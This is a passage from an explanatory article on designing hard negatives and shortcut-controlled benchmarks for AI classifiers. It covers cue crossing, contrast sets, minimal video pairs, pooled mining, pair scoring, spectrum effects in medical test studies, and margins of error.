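| Neither | "Consider it done." | "The train left at noon." |

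If all eight cells are the same size, half of the sentences with each combination of the two cues are promises. Every rule that uses only these cues then scores exactly 50%, because the total variation distance is zero.

The items can still contain other cues. If all 50 negatives in the top row were questions, a rule that rejected only questions would score 62.5%. Including negatives that aren't questions, such as "I promised to call you last night", weakens that cue. "Consider it done" is a promise only in reply to a request, so that item has to include the request. The other items then need a preceding line too, or the presence of one would reveal the answer.

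Some features are part of the concept, so the builder can't include positives that lack them. For instance, nobody can promise to have done something yesterday, so no positive example can be about the past. The builder can still add negatives about the future, such as "It will probably rain tonight", to check that the system doesn't accept every statement about the future as a promise.

Crossing also requires many more sentences as cues are added. Two yes-or-no cues require eight cells, but five require 64, or 3,200 sentences at 50 per cell. A practical compromise is to cross the two or three most likely cues and measure how well the others predict the correct answer.

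#### Checking the items

The builder should check the promises as carefully as the negatives. "I'll call you tonight" could be a promise or just a plan, which is why the example adds "without fail". If people who haven't seen the labels disagree about a sentence, the builder should drop or rewrite it. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice data sets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

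Builders should expect to discard some items. When Delisle and Perona reviewed candidates for their edited-image benchmark, they discarded 511 of 2,287, about 22%. The rate was 41% for edits that changed whether an object was present. At the overall rate of 22%, a builder who wants 1,000 usable items has to draft about 1,300.

The next step is to run the baselines, which for the promise test include the keyword rule, the first-person rule, a word-count classifier, and a language model that sees only the preceding line. Chen recommends reporting a system's score beside the best score that any content-free rule achieves on the same items. The builder should choose the rules in advance, or on half of the items and test them on the rest, because the best of many rules tried afterwards will look better than it is.

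People can run such checks on existing benchmarks too. *Video-Index* (2026) audits 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks for shortcuts, using up to 300 questions from each. For most benchmarks, the reference score is Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy with 32 frames of the video. The models answer once, without tools or retries, so the audit may miss shortcuts that a system could find with more effort.

The builder needs to repeat all of these checks after changing anything. Balepur and colleagues found that earlier repairs to multiple-choice benchmarks fixed the intended fault but added new ones. For example, the extra options in *MMLU-Pro* lowered accuracy but left some questions with more than one correct answer.

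#### Reading the results

Suppose a system gives these answers on the promise test, with 50 sentences in each cell:

| Cues in the sentence | Says yes to promises | Says yes to negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "promise" and first person | 98% | 46% |
| "promise" only | 70% | 4% |
| First person only | 94% | 28% |
| Neither | 58% | 2% |

The system's balanced accuracy is 80%, but its answers depend on surface cues. A first-person subject raises the rate of yes answers by 32 points among promises and 34 among negatives, while the word "promise" raises it by 8 and 10. The margin of error on each cue's average effect is about 7 points, so the system clearly responds to the first person and probably responds a little to the word. If a builder had written only hard negatives like "This film shows promise", the system would have been right on 96% of them, and the builder would have missed its main weakness,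 which is its reliance on the first person.

Delisle and Perona's results show the same need for a breakdown. Almost all of the encoders did very badly when two objects swapped colours, but pass rates ranged from 17% to 52% across models when only one object changed colour. A model may only have to notice a new colour to pass the colour-change items. In a swap, both colours are present before and after, so the model has to link each one to the right object.

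Accuracy on positives should also be reported separately. Beňová and colleagues tested a component of the model BLIP-2 that predicts whether an image and a caption match. It was right on 63% of the benchmark's balanced pairs. On pairs that several models had retrieved and people had judged, it rejected 94% of the wrong ones but also 77–87% of the correct ones.

In a multiple-choice test, a wrong option can be designed to attract test-takers who use a particular shortcut. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) does this for 320 questions about videos that last 15 minutes on average. Each question has a distractor that seems right to someone who has seen only part of the item, such as the question alone or a short, striking clip. People check that the full video determines the answer and that the distractor is plausible from the partial view.

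If a question has four options and errors are spread evenly across the three wrong ones, a third of a system's mistakes would fall on that distractor. A much larger share would suggest that the system relies on the partial view. But the distractor may also be the most plausible wrong answer for a system that has watched the whole video and misunderstood it. Comparing the system's answers with and without the rest of the video would help distinguish these explanations.

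### When random negatives are right

The promise test would be a poor guide to how well the system works on office emails. Suppose 2% of sentences in those emails are promises and the system still finds 80% of them. Out of 10,000 sentences, it would find 160 promises. If it accepted 20% of the other sentences, as it did in the test, it would raise 1,960 false alarms, and only 8% of the sentences it flagged would be promises.

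Ordinary sentences are easier than that. If 80% of the negatives in the emails have neither cue, 18% have only the first person, and 1% fall into each of the other two groups, the rates in the table imply about 700 false alarms. The share of flagged sentences that are promises then rises to 19%. This estimate may still be too pessimistic, because the builder chose first-person negatives that sound like promises, whereas emails contain many sentences like "I had lunch with Sam". The best way to estimate performance on emails is to label a random sample of them.

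Negatives have to be sampled from the wrong answers the system will encounter in use. In some search systems, for example, a second stage receives only the documents that the first stage ranked highly. Representative negatives for the second stage are therefore the first stage's wrong results, because negatives drawn from the whole collection are unrealistically easy.

Random negatives are also useful for checking that the basics work. If a system can't tell a promise from a remark about a train, it may have received its instructions in the wrong format, or a programming error may have reversed the labels. It makes sense to find such problems before spending weeks writing hard negatives. Random negatives can also reveal weaknesses the builder didn't think to test.

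#### The same problem in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied what happens when the comparison group is too easy to tell apart from the patients. A diagnostic test's accuracy depends on which sick and healthy people are in the study, which is known as a spectrum effect. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people known to have the disease separately from people without it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the others the "healthiest of the healthy". The study then overestimates both the share of sick people that the test detects and the share of healthy people that it clears.

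It cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in which case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among sick people divided by the odds among healthy people. A test that classifies 80% of each group correctly has a ratio of 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16. Tripling the ratio to 48 corresponds to classifying about 87% of each group correctly, so the exaggeration in this case is about 7 percentage points.

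*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy. Across all the sources of bias it examined, the effects were generally stronger on how well tests detected sick people than on how well they ruled out disease in healthy people. This suggests that benchmark builders should be as careful about easy positives as about easy negatives.

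These findings don't mean that doctors should evaluate every test on the hardest cases. Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, argues that spectrum effects can be an advantage when researchers first investigate a test. A new test that can't tell severe illness from health isn't worth developing. To estimate how the test will perform in a clinic, however, the study's participants have to closely resemble the clinic's patients.

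Testing for a cue requires a different comparison, using examples that have either the cue or the target property but not both. If researchers suspect that a test for pneumonia merely detects fever, they need to try it on people who have a fever but no pneumonia, and on people who have pneumonia but no fever. Both groups may be rare in the clinic, just as the sentence "This film shows promise" may be rare in emails.

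### What different methods cost and control

Hard negatives can come from experts, from existing data or from the errors of other models. Each source keeps different things constant.

| Method | Main cost | What stays the same | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast sets (Gardner and colleagues) | Experts' time, usually 1–3 minutes per item | Nearly all of the original item | Difficulty, and differences the experts overlooked |
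| Minimal video pairs (Krojer and colleagues) | A large supply of labelled videos to match | The question and much of the scene | Unnoticed differences between the recordings |
| Pooled mining (Beňová and colleagues) | Running several models and judging their results | The query and the correct item | The ways in which each negative is wrong |

#### Contrast sets

To make a contrast set, Gardner and colleagues take an item from an existing test and make small changes that usually reverse the correct answer. In a film review, for instance, they changed a complaint that a director's efforts "add up to so very little" to say that the efforts succeeded. Researchers who know the task well make the changes without seeing any model's answers, because those answers could bias the items towards that model's weaknesses.

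Editing 1,000 items takes 17–50 hours at 1–3 minutes each. Tasks with complicated answers take longer. Items that test whether a program has worked out a sentence's grammar took 15 minutes each, or 250 hours per 1,000.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten data sets, and the models they tested did worse on all of them than on the original test sets. On the film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored about 94% on both versions. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out who or what an expression refers to, the model's score fell by 15 points and people's by 7. Almost half of the model's fall could therefore be due to harder or less clear items.

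The model's score fell most on DROP, from 80 to 54. DROP's questions require counting and arithmetic over a passage. Some of the edits added a reasoning step, which makes a question harder even for a system that uses no shortcuts. But the model scored 68 on those questions and only 47 on questions where the edit changed the order of events, so the extra steps don't explain the whole fall. The researchers could compare these groups because they had recorded the purpose of each edit.

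#### Minimal video pairs

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) pairs similar videos instead of editing them. The videos in each pair share a question but have opposite answers, and a system gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A system that ignores the videos gives the same answer twice and fails every pair.

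The benchmark has 55,000 questions based on nine sources of video, including robot recordings and psychological tests of intuitive physics. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, software matched the videos automatically. Automatic matching allows the benchmark to be much larger than a set of handwritten items, but it gives less control over how the paired videos differ. A careful edit changes one element, whereas two separate recordings may also differ in lighting or camera angle. If such a difference is correlated with the answer, a system could use it to get both videos right.

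People scored 92.9% on the pairs, while the best open model in 2025 scored 40.2% and guessing would score 25%. *TimeBlind* (2026) controls the visual content more tightly. Its paired videos have the same static content and differ only in how events unfold, and each pair comes with complementary questions. The best of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded on 48.2% of 600 pairs, while people succeeded on 98.2%.

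*TimeBlind* concludes that models rely heavily on static cues. A model that used only these cues would give the same answers for both videos and score zero, so they can't fully explain the best model's score. That model's failures could come from relying on static cues or from misjudging the movement. Counting how often it gave identical answers for both videos in the pairs it failed would help distinguish these causes.

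#### Pooled mining

Beňová and colleagues pooled the wrong answers from several models' top ten results, a method that produces negatives a human writer might never think of. But a retrieved photograph can be wrong in several ways at once, so when a system fails on one, we can't tell which element it missed.

Most of the work is judging the results. Three people each labelled 4,000 entries for one part of the study, and OpenAI's o3 model labelled 6,554 image-caption pairs for another, at a cost of about $6. On a sample of 705 pairs, o3 agreed with an expert 89% of the time but rejected about a third of the correct ones. These figures imply that the expert would have accepted roughly 10% of the pairs that o3 called wrong. If the same rate held for the whole pool, even a perfect system would seem to make many mistakes.

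The labels are also hard to reuse. Between 29% and 62% of each model's top ten came from that model alone, so a new model would probably retrieve many items that nobody had judged. Beňová and colleagues estimate that counting these items as wrong would lower the share of queries with a correct first result by 6 to 23 points. Every new model therefore needs some new labels, while a contrast set works for any model that can read the items.

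Contrast sets are usually best for testing a named cue because their items differ in few other ways. Automatic matching suits large collections that already have labels, and pooled mining suits questions about search. A builder can also look through mined errors for new cues, then have people write items for those cues without seeing any model's answers.

### Scoring pairs and groups

The main advantage of scoring items together, as with the minimal video pairs, is that a system gets no credit for giving the same answer to both. But pair scores can be lower than ordinary accuracy even when there is no shortcut. If a system is right on 75% of single items, its pair score can be anywhere from 50% to 75%, depending on whether its errors fall in the same pairs. If its errors are independent, the score would be about 56%. Similarly, the 40.2% on video pairs is compatible with single-video accuracy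 anywhere from 40% to 70%.

Larger groups exaggerate differences further. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes IntPhys2, a benchmark in which each scene has four clips, two physically possible and two impossible. Suppose a test like this gave credit only when all four answers were right. If errors were independent, a person who was right on 97% of single clips would pass 89% of the scenes, while a system that was right on 75% would pass 32%. The gap would grow from 22 points to 57. The builder should therefore report single-item accuracy and the chance level alongside the group score.

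It also helps to compare the pair score with the score expected if errors on the two versions were independent. On Gardner and colleagues' film reviews, the model got both versions right 78% of the time. Multiplying its accuracies on the original and edited versions gives 79%, so the pair score adds almost no information beyond those two accuracies.

The grammar test uses sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, "with" belongs to "demanded". The program was right on 65% of the original sentences and 46% of the edited ones. If its errors were independent, it would have gotten both versions right in 30% of the pairs, but it did so in only 17%. In about 76% of the pairs, it was right on exactly one version, as would happen if it chose the same kind of attachment both times. Accuracy on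 single sentences would not have revealed this pattern.

The builder also has to work out the chance level for the scoring method used. Chance is 16.7% when two images must be matched with two captions in both directions, as in CompoSET, but 25% when the task is only to pick the right caption for each image.

### How many items are enough?

If a system is right on a share p of n independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

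1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 hard negatives and an accuracy of 75%, this is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 8.5 points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items:

| Number of items | Margin of error at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12.0 points |
| 100 | 8.5 points |
| 300 | 4.9 points |
| 800 | 3.0 points |
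| 1,800 | 2.0 points |

These numbers apply separately to each score the builder wants to report. A test with 1,000 random negatives and 50 hard ones measures performance much more precisely on the random ones than on the hard ones. Delisle and Perona prefer at least 50 items for each type of edit, which is enough to detect a collapse in the score but not a difference of 5 points. With pair scoring, n is the number of pairs, so 200 items in 100 pairs count as 100.

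Comparing two systems on the same items is more precise than comparing their separate margins of error. Suppose one system is right on 80 of 100 items and the other on 75. Only the first is right on ten items, and only the second is right on five. The margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 7.5 points, compared with 11.5 if each system had answered a different set of 100 items. The difference is smaller than either margin, so it doesn't establish which system is better.

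The formula assumes that items are independent, but edited versions of one original often aren't. A system that misreads a scene may fail on every edit of it. Delisle and Perona edited each scene many times, and they report that correcting for this dependence widened their margins of error by 27–71%, although the interval they give for their best model is no wider than it was before the correction. If the reported range is right, their 1,776 items provide as much information as about 600 to 1,100 independent ones.

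Several edits per scene are still useful because they show whether a system fails on the scene or on a particular edit. But if a system tends to succeed or fail on a whole situation, the promise test would give a more precise overall score with 400 sentences about 400 different situations than with eight versions of each of 50 situations. If the builder does use eight versions, they should calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole situations, not single sentences.
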